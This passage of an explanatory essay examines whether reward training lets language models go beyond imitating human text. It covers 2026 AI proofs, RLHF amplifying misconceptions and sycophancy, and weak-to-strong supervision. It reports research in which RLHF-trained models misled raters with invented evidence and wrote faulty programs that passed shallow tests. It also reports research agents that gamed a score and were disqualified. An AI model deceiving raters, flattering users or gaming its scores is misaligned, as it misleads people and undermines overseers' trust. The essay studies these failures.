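*The Invisible Leash* (2025) similarly concludes that current training mostly preserves the range of problems a base model can solve and does little to expand it. The paper considers it unlikely that rewards alone could produce advanced reasoning in a model as weak as GPT-2, released in 2019. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) cites work by Morris and colleagues (2026), which suggests that the gains come less from new knowledge than from activating or rearranging abilities the base model already had.

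One reply is that pass@*k* overstates base models' ability. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) points out that a model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. With enough attempts, it can also succeed by luck. A model that guesses the right number 1% of the time will have a pass@256 of 92%, and blind guessing on a four-option question gives a pass@16 of 99%. When the researchers counted an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct, the trained models scored higher than the base models at every value of *k*. This is a serious objection to comparisons at large *k*, but a chain of thought is harder to judge than a number, and the new measure is only as reliable as those judgments.

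Others object that the early experiments were too short or covered the wrong subjects. *The Invisible Leash* describes the view that base models catch up only in areas where their original training was thorough, such as mathematics, and that training with rewards can greatly extend their abilities elsewhere. Researchers at Nvidia argued this in 2025 after training a small model on a wide range of tasks for much longer than usual. They reported that it learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in every attempt.

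*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that standard training tends to stay within the base model's limits, because a problem with no correct sample provides nothing to reinforce. Those are also the problems on which the model most needs a new approach. The paper argues that a curriculum can move the limit by choosing what the model practises on first, to prepare it for hard problems. It counts an ability as new if the trained model can solve problems that the base model failed, given the same large number of attempts.

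A curriculum could help by making correct samples more common. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 64 samples has only a 0.6% chance of containing a correct one. If practice on easier problems first raises the success rate to 2%, that chance rises to 73%, and training on the hard problem can begin.

The same arithmetic makes the two sides look closer. Suppose a solution takes 100 steps and the base model gets each step right 90% of the time. It will complete the solution about once in 38,000 attempts, so even 256 attempts will almost never produce a complete solution. If training raises the success rate on each step to 99%, the model will complete the solution 37% of the time. Training has only made each step more reliable, which is sharpening, but in practice the model can now solve a problem it couldn't before.

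Sharpening is enough for the thrown-ball question, because a base model should already answer it correctly at least occasionally. The dispute matters for problems whose solution nobody has written down.

An earlier program, AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, showed that learning from a checkable result needs no human examples. It learned the board game Go by playing against itself, starting with random moves and knowing only the rules. Within days, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. That version had learned partly from records of human games.

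Go is unusually well suited to this method. Every game has a winner, so even two players who move at random produce a success to reinforce. The opponent also improves at the same rate as the learner, which works like a curriculum. A language model that started from random text would never produce a correct proof. Imitation training makes it good enough to succeed occasionally, and rewards can then reinforce those successes.

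### Proofs that went against expert opinion

In the autumn of 2026, AI models settled several famous problems in mathematics and computer science, and some of the answers were the opposite of what most experts expected. These results are the strongest evidence against a general imitation ceiling, because models that could only give the answer most experts give would not have reached them.

The clearest case is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with *n* variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to decide whether any choice of values satisfies every condition. Trying all the choices takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that no method could avoid this exponential growth, meaning that for some constant *c* above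 zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps on the hardest puzzles.

OpenAI announced on 26 October that its model had proved this false, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Lance Fortnow describes the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a much smaller factor, the new algorithm takes

2^(*O*(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*))

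steps. The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of *n*, which is what the hypothesis ruled out. The proof has a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, for a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. Anthropic published its own refutation, also with a Lean proof, and two researchers soon wrote simpler ones.

Bill Gasarch, who writes the same blog with Fortnow, had recorded what experts thought beforehand. His Computational Complexity post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) published a two-year-old draft that called the Exponential Time Hypothesis and two other conjectures widely believed. The other two concerned how quickly a computer can find three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and how quickly it can find the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. Anthropic's AI refuted these two. The best methods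 known before took on the order of *n*² and *n*³ steps, and the new ones take about *n*^1.9992 and *n*^2.9995.

The draft also openly states the grounds for these beliefs. Many people had looked for faster algorithms without finding any, which Gasarch noted was not mathematical evidence, and the rest was opinion. Practical experience could not have exposed the error either, because OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every possibility on any puzzle small enough for a computer to store. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm does anything different only when the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits.

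These beliefs differed from the misconception about the thrown ball because the experts knew they had no proof. But the imitation ceiling concerns the most common answer in a model's training text, and here that answer was wrong. A perfect imitator of complexity theorists, sampled at low temperature, would have said the hypothesis was probably true. Some people may have suspected it was false, but none had written a proof for a model to copy.

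Matrix multiplication is another example. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices, which are square grids of numbers, takes about *n*³ multiplications if done in the obvious way. In 1969 Volker Strassen reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.81, and decades of later work brought it to about 2.371. The exponent can't be less than 2, because the result has *n*² entries, and many researchers expected the answer to be 2. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI's model proved the lowest possible exponent is 9/4. For matrices with 10,000 rows, ignoring constant factors, that means about a billion operations, compared with about a hundred million if the exponent were 2.

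The proof has two halves. In October OpenAI published a method that reaches 9/4, and several people have since proved this result in other ways. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) also writes the method out explicitly. In November OpenAI published the proof that no method can do better. It assumes that a faster method exists and uses it to compress a certain kind of network repeatedly, until the network is smaller than another theorem allows. The exponent of 9/4 has a Lean proof.

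The model also found a way to multiply whole numbers faster than most experts thought possible. The previous record for two *n*-digit numbers was about *n* log *n* steps. David Harvey, a mathematician who helped set that record, wrote in October that this was widely believed to be the best possible. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the new running time as roughly *n*(log *n*)^0.9999999999999, so that belief was wrong, even though the new method saves less than one part in a trillion for numbers with a billion digits. Aaronson expects no practical use for the corresponding method for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing.

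The models sometimes confirmed what experts believed and sometimes contradicted it. Aaronson lists one result, about whether randomness helps computers with very little memory, whose truth "was never in serious doubt". He also lists the Unique Games Conjecture, on which experts had disagreed. Another result answered a question about quantum computers that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had posed in 2007, and the answer was the opposite of what most researchers had expected. A model that had only learned to deny popular beliefs would have got the first result wrong, and it could not have produced proofs.

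### How the models found the proofs

OpenAI's October results came from an internal model that it had not released. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive chatbot service. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate in *On mass-produced math* that each result took between 1 and 20 million tokens and cost between $100 and $1,000. Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with 14 million tokens of output and no human input.

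OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems, and it produced results on 372 of them, or 9%. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) adds that none of these results brings mathematicians closer to settling whether P equals NP, the most famous question in the field. Such a low success rate is tolerable when people can tell which attempts succeeded. Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results soon after the release. Such checks are valuable because results without them can contain undetected errors. OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry papers, none of which had a Lean proof, because of a sign error.

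When they announced the results, neither company described how it had trained these models. Checkable rewards very probably played a large part, because they are the standard way to train reasoning models and they work well for mathematics. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so outsiders can't reconstruct how the model found most of the others.

These results refute the imitation ceiling for language models in general, but not for imitation training on its own. The models were first trained to imitate text, but they then went through post-training, and each used millions of tokens on a problem. A base model might in principle find such proofs by combining facts that different people knew, as the small models in Abreu and colleagues' experiment did over a single step. But a hundred-page proof requires many such steps, and a model that gets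 each one right only most of the time will almost never finish. Reward training makes each step more reliable, and a long search lets the model abandon steps that fail.

A proof checker can also improve results without any further training. If a base model wrote a correct proof once in 10,000 attempts, the checker could discard the other 9,999. To learn how much the training and the checker each contribute, a company would have to give a base model and its post-trained version the same problems, the same number of tokens and the same checker. If the base model found even a few of the proofs, imitation and selection would be enough for those, though they would take more computation.

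Mathematics is also unusually well suited to this training, because a program can recognise a correct proof that no person has seen before. The thrown-ball question has a reliable answer key, which is nearly as good. But *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, notes that programs mostly can't score open-ended helpfulness. The same is true of answers to many questions on which people share false beliefs, such as what causes crime or whether a diet is worth following. Developers have to rely on people to judge these answers, and those people may share the false belief.

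## Training on human judgement when answers cannot be checked

When no program can check an answer, developers usually show people two answers and ask which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and developers use its scores instead of test results to train the language model. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If enough raters share a misconception, RLHF can bring back an error that the language model had mostly avoided.

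### From preferences to rewards

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives every answer a score *r*. The probability *P* that a rater prefers answer *a* to answer *b* depends only on the difference between their scores:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*ₐ − *r*_b))), or equivalently *r*ₐ − *r*_b = ln(*P* / (1 − *P*))

Suppose raters compare two explanations of the thrown ball, a correct one in which only gravity acts and a wrong one that adds a fading upward force. If 60% of raters prefer the wrong explanation, it scores ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than the correct one.

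The developer then trains the model to earn high scores, usually with the penalty described earlier for moving away from its starting point. If β is the strength of that penalty, training in the ideal case multiplies the odds of the wrong answer against the right one by e^(0.41/β), or 1.5^(1/β). The table shows the result for a model that gives only these two answers.

| Wrong answers before training | After training, strong penalty (β = 1) | After training, weak penalty (β = 0.1) |
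|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 10% | 14% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 5% |

With a weak penalty, training turns a model that was right 90% of the time into one that is wrong 87% of the time, even though 40% of the raters knew the right answer. A model that rarely made the error before training is much less likely to end up this way.

Random mistakes by raters do not have this effect, because guesses split evenly between the right and wrong answers. The wrong answer scores higher only if raters who hold the misconception outnumber those who know the answer, though both groups can be small. If 20% hold the misconception, 10% know the answer and 70% guess, 55% of choices go to the wrong answer, and training with a weak penalty then increases the odds of that answer sevenfold.

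Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result. Sycophancy means agreeing with a user's belief even when it is false, and a user can imply a belief without stating it, for example by asking how quickly the force of a throw fades. Let *w* be the share of the model's answers that agree with the false belief before training. Training changes that share by

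*w*(1 − *w*)(*M*_agree − *M*_correct) / *Z*

where *M*_agree and *M*_correct are the averages of e^(*r*/β) over the answers that agree with the user and those that don't, and *Z* is the average over all answers. The exponential gives great weight to the highest scores. Corrections can therefore score better on average and still lose ground, if a few agreeable answers score extremely well. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement, and that this changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried.

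One proposal is to subtract a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its starting level. This should help when the user reveals the false belief, but it would not help when raters share a misconception that the user never mentions.

### What raters approve

The calculation treats raters' preferences as fixed, but a model can learn to change their minds. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with two small models, one for questions about long stories and one for programming. Each story question had two options, the correct answer and the wrong answer that most readers had chosen. The model picked one and argued for it. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students, then had three minutes to decide which was right. For the programming task, ten students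 with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in raters' approval (points) | Raters' error rate before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Stories, general chat preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' answers were barely more accurate after training. When answering questions about stories, the trained model supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and in one version raters did worse than chance. For programming, the reward imitated raters' habit of trying a couple of easy inputs, and the model learned to write faulty programs that passed such tests. The model learned to defend the popular wrong answer about a story successfully, although misreading a story isn't a stable false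 belief like belief in impetus. The raters had very little time, though, and the models are now old.

More recent studies find that raters share some errors but not others. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators corrected suggestions from an AI, and those with a favourable view of AI left more of its errors uncorrected. This comparison covers less than half of the annotators, because the rest skipped the survey about their attitudes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that raters favour answers that match their own beliefs, and that tired raters may prefer longer ones.

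Other ratings seem to express hardly any preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that identical content received ratings across the entire scale in one large dataset. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's choices between unfamiliar texts, and the people failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Wu also corrupted the labels used to train reward models. Corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels halved the reward signal but barely changed the result of the usual accuracy check. With half the labels corrupted, picking answers by their reward worked no better than picking at random.

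A misconception doesn't need to affect nearly so many labels. Raters only have to favour it more often than the correct answer on the questions it concerns, and an average over all questions could easily hide that.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

Raters may also know less than the model they are training. To study this, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human with a small model. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained a much stronger model on those labels. They then measured the performance gap recovered:

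PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80%, and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered three quarters of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

The researchers used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. On 22 language tasks, the strongest students typically recovered about half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of it with the weakest teachers, but more than 40% when teacher and student were closer in strength. When predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, as reward models do, students usually recovered only about 10%.

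A student model can be more accurate than the teacher that labelled its training data, for much the same reason that a majority vote can be more accurate than the individual voters. Suppose a teacher mislabels 30% of subtraction problems at random. The student cannot tell from a problem whether its label is wrong, so its best prediction is always the correct answer, with 70% confidence. But if the teacher follows the smaller-from-larger rule, subtracting the smaller digit in each column from the larger, the labels are wrong exactly when a problem requires borrowing. The student can learn that pattern, and with unlimited data it would reproduce all of the teacher's errors.

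Burns and colleagues confirmed this by changing the kind of errors the teacher made while keeping its accuracy the same. In an experiment on science questions, they gave the teacher a subset of the student's own internal features, so that the student could reproduce the teacher's mistakes. The student was barely more accurate than the teacher. When they instead flipped correct labels at random, the student was far more accurate than its labels. When they added random flips to the reproducible mistakes, the student removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones, and ended up about as accurate as the teacher had been before the flips.

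Copying became even easier when the researchers wrote the teacher's opinion into each question. The gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002.

One remedy is to reward the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mostly because the student copied fewer errors. It helped much less when the question contained the teacher's opinion, recovering only about 5% of the gap.

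Larger student models also copied fewer of the small teacher model's errors. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for human teachers, because future models will probably represent human behaviour well. A small model's mistakes are obscure, but a model trained on many explanations involving a fading force should be able to predict a rater's impetus error easily.

### Later tests of label errors

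Labels do the most damage when they are wrong in the same places as the student. *SIMIT* (2026) measures this overlap as

δ = Cov(*L*, *M*) / Var(*M*)

where *L* stands for the errors in the labels and *M* for the model's own errors. Label errors unrelated to the question can be quite common without changing the best solution. Errors concentrated where the model already fails reinforce those failures.

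Goel and colleagues found a similar pattern with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. Students gained more when their errors differed from the teacher's. The correlation between similarity of errors and gain was −0.85, and it weakened to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy. On average, the teachers scored 79.2% and the trained students 82.5%, against a ceiling of 86.3%, so the students recovered about 46% of the gap between teacher and ceiling. If a model has learned a misconception from human text, its errors will match its raters' errors on those questions, which is the case where students gained less.

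*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studied teachers that rely on misleading clues. For example, a teacher may tell cows from camels partly by the background, because cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts. In their theory, a student with enough labels always beats the teacher if unusual backgrounds are equally common in the teacher's and the student's training examples. If they aren't, the student can fail however many labels it gets. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about helped across ten pairs of models.

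A teacher's accuracy therefore doesn't determine how useful it is. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an example of two sets of teachers with the same average squared error, 5. A student trained on one set ends up with an error of 3, while a student trained on the other ends up with 6. The second student does worse because its teachers' largest errors are of a type it can represent, so it inherits them instead of filtering them out. The proofs cover only students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, which excludes ordinary training of a whole language model.

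In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe how researchers at Anthropic had AI agents look for better training methods. Two people spent seven days tuning known methods for predicting chat preferences and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine Claude agents reached 0.97 in five more days. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also recovered 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, but one of their methods gave no significant improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system.

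These results show that good methods exist for particular pairs of models, but the agents found them by repeatedly checking their scores against hidden correct labels. Nobody has such labels for questions that people can't answer. In the chat task, many of the "correct" labels were human preferences, so a model could close the gap partly by learning the raters' shared mistakes.

### Finding a correct minority

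Comparing raters can't reveal an error they all share. If every rater's estimate is 10 too high, their answers look the same as if the truth were 10 higher and they were all correct. Li and Cai prove a version of this for weak teachers, showing that even unlimited unlabelled data may not be enough to identify which teacher to trust, though a limited number of verified answers can be.

Another option is to ask people how they think others will answer, as well as what they think themselves, then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed this method in 2017. Suppose 60% of people say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but the average prediction is that 80% will. "No" gets 40% of the answers when people expected 20%, so the method correctly chooses "no" (the capital is Harrisburg).

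The rule works if people know how popular each answer would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Suppose they know that 90% would say yes if it were true and 60% if it were false, but are unsure whether it is true. Their average prediction for "yes" must then fall between 60% and 90%. If the claim is false, 60% say yes, which is less than predicted, so the rule correctly picks "no". If it is true, 90% say yes, which is more than predicted, so the rule correctly picks "yes". A majority vote would pick "yes" in both cases and be wrong when the claim is false.

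The rule fails if people assume that others agree with them. Suppose everyone in the invented physics class expects 90% of the class to share their answer, with the rest split evenly among the other three answers. The class would then predict about 42% for the fading force, which actually gets 45%, and about 29% for gravity alone, which gets 30%. The fading force exceeds its prediction by more, so the rule selects the misconception. Experts may not supply good predictions either, since fewer than half of the physics instructors in Maries and Singh's study could name the most common error on this question.

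*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) adapts the rule to groups of language models. Instead of asking the models for predictions, it estimates how likely one model is to give an answer when another has given a particular answer. For each option, it adds up the votes and subtracts the number expected from these probabilities:

advantage(*s*) = votes for *s* − expected votes for *s*

The option with the largest advantage wins. This could help when models' errors follow a recognisable pattern. But a person who knows that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania can also know that most people get it wrong, and how often models agree may not reflect that kind of knowledge. Asking the models directly might not help much, since those tested by Worden and colleagues were only slightly better than chance at naming pupils' most common error.

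*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a different approach, which labels many statements true or false so that the labels are logically consistent and the model can predict each one from the others. On TruthfulQA, a model trained on these labels did as well as one trained on correct labels. So at least for the false beliefs in that test, the model could distinguish truth from popular error without anyone telling it the answers.

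However, a false theory can be consistent. Krestnikov's small models did not favour correct algebra over a single wrong rule when both were equally common. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) warns that some other feature may be more prominent to a model than truth. If that feature were what most people believe, the method could produce a coherent set of misconceptions.

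### Expert raters and debate

Hiring raters who know the subject can shift the reward from favouring the misconception to favouring the correct answer. Suppose raters prefer whichever explanation of the thrown ball matches their own answer, and choose at random if neither does. In the weakest Pittsburgh group, 76% would prefer the fading force, and its reward would be 1.15 higher than that of the correct answer, gravity alone. Among students who had finished the calculus-based course, 65% would prefer gravity alone, and its reward would be 0.62 higher than that of the fading force.

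Evaluators need time as well as skill. Wen, Zhong and colleagues recruited experienced readers and programmers, and the models still misled them. Groups of three to five people with no time limit supplied the correct answers to the story questions, but checking this carefully is too expensive for most training data. Experts can also share a false belief. Before October 2026, for example, complexity theorists would probably have preferred an answer that endorsed the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

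Debate is meant to help judges who know less than the model. Two models argue for opposite answers, and each can point out flaws in the other's case. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people who judged debates about stories they couldn't read chose the correct answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any arguments. In the study by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, where only one model argued, raters became less accurate after RLHF. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that the opponent explains the contrasting results, but an opponent could have exposed invented evidence.

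The debaters in Khan's experiment could quote from the story, and software confirmed which quotations were genuine, but no single text can settle arguments about diet or crime. A judge who already believes in impetus may also find the debater who defends it more convincing, unless the other debater can give an example where that belief is plainly wrong.

Replacing the human judge with a model introduces the model's own errors. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers without an answer key and found that the models gave higher marks to those whose mistakes resembled their own. One large Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model's answers correct 71% of the time and a Llama model's 67% of the time, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). The bias remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

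### Open-ended work

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They asked leading AI agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. These are first results, and the researchers plan to repeat the test with newer models. The gap would be expected if training works best where a program can supply millions of reliable rewards, but the rejections alone don't show that training caused it.

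Anthropic's agents are a partial counterexample, because they came up with their own research ideas and did much better than two human researchers. But they could measure their progress with a single number, and Anthropic acknowledges that it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation. Some agents also tried to game the score. One noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually correct, so it had the student model choose that answer and ignore the teacher model. Anthropic disqualified that entry.

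*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* offers evidence that training for open-ended tasks can improve without better raters. It reports that an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4 and trained without human labels performed as well on average as one trained with them, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. This comparison does not measure how good either assistant is at open-ended work. A more direct test would use questions whose answers become known later, such as forecasts, and check whether raters had preferred the answers that turned out to be right.
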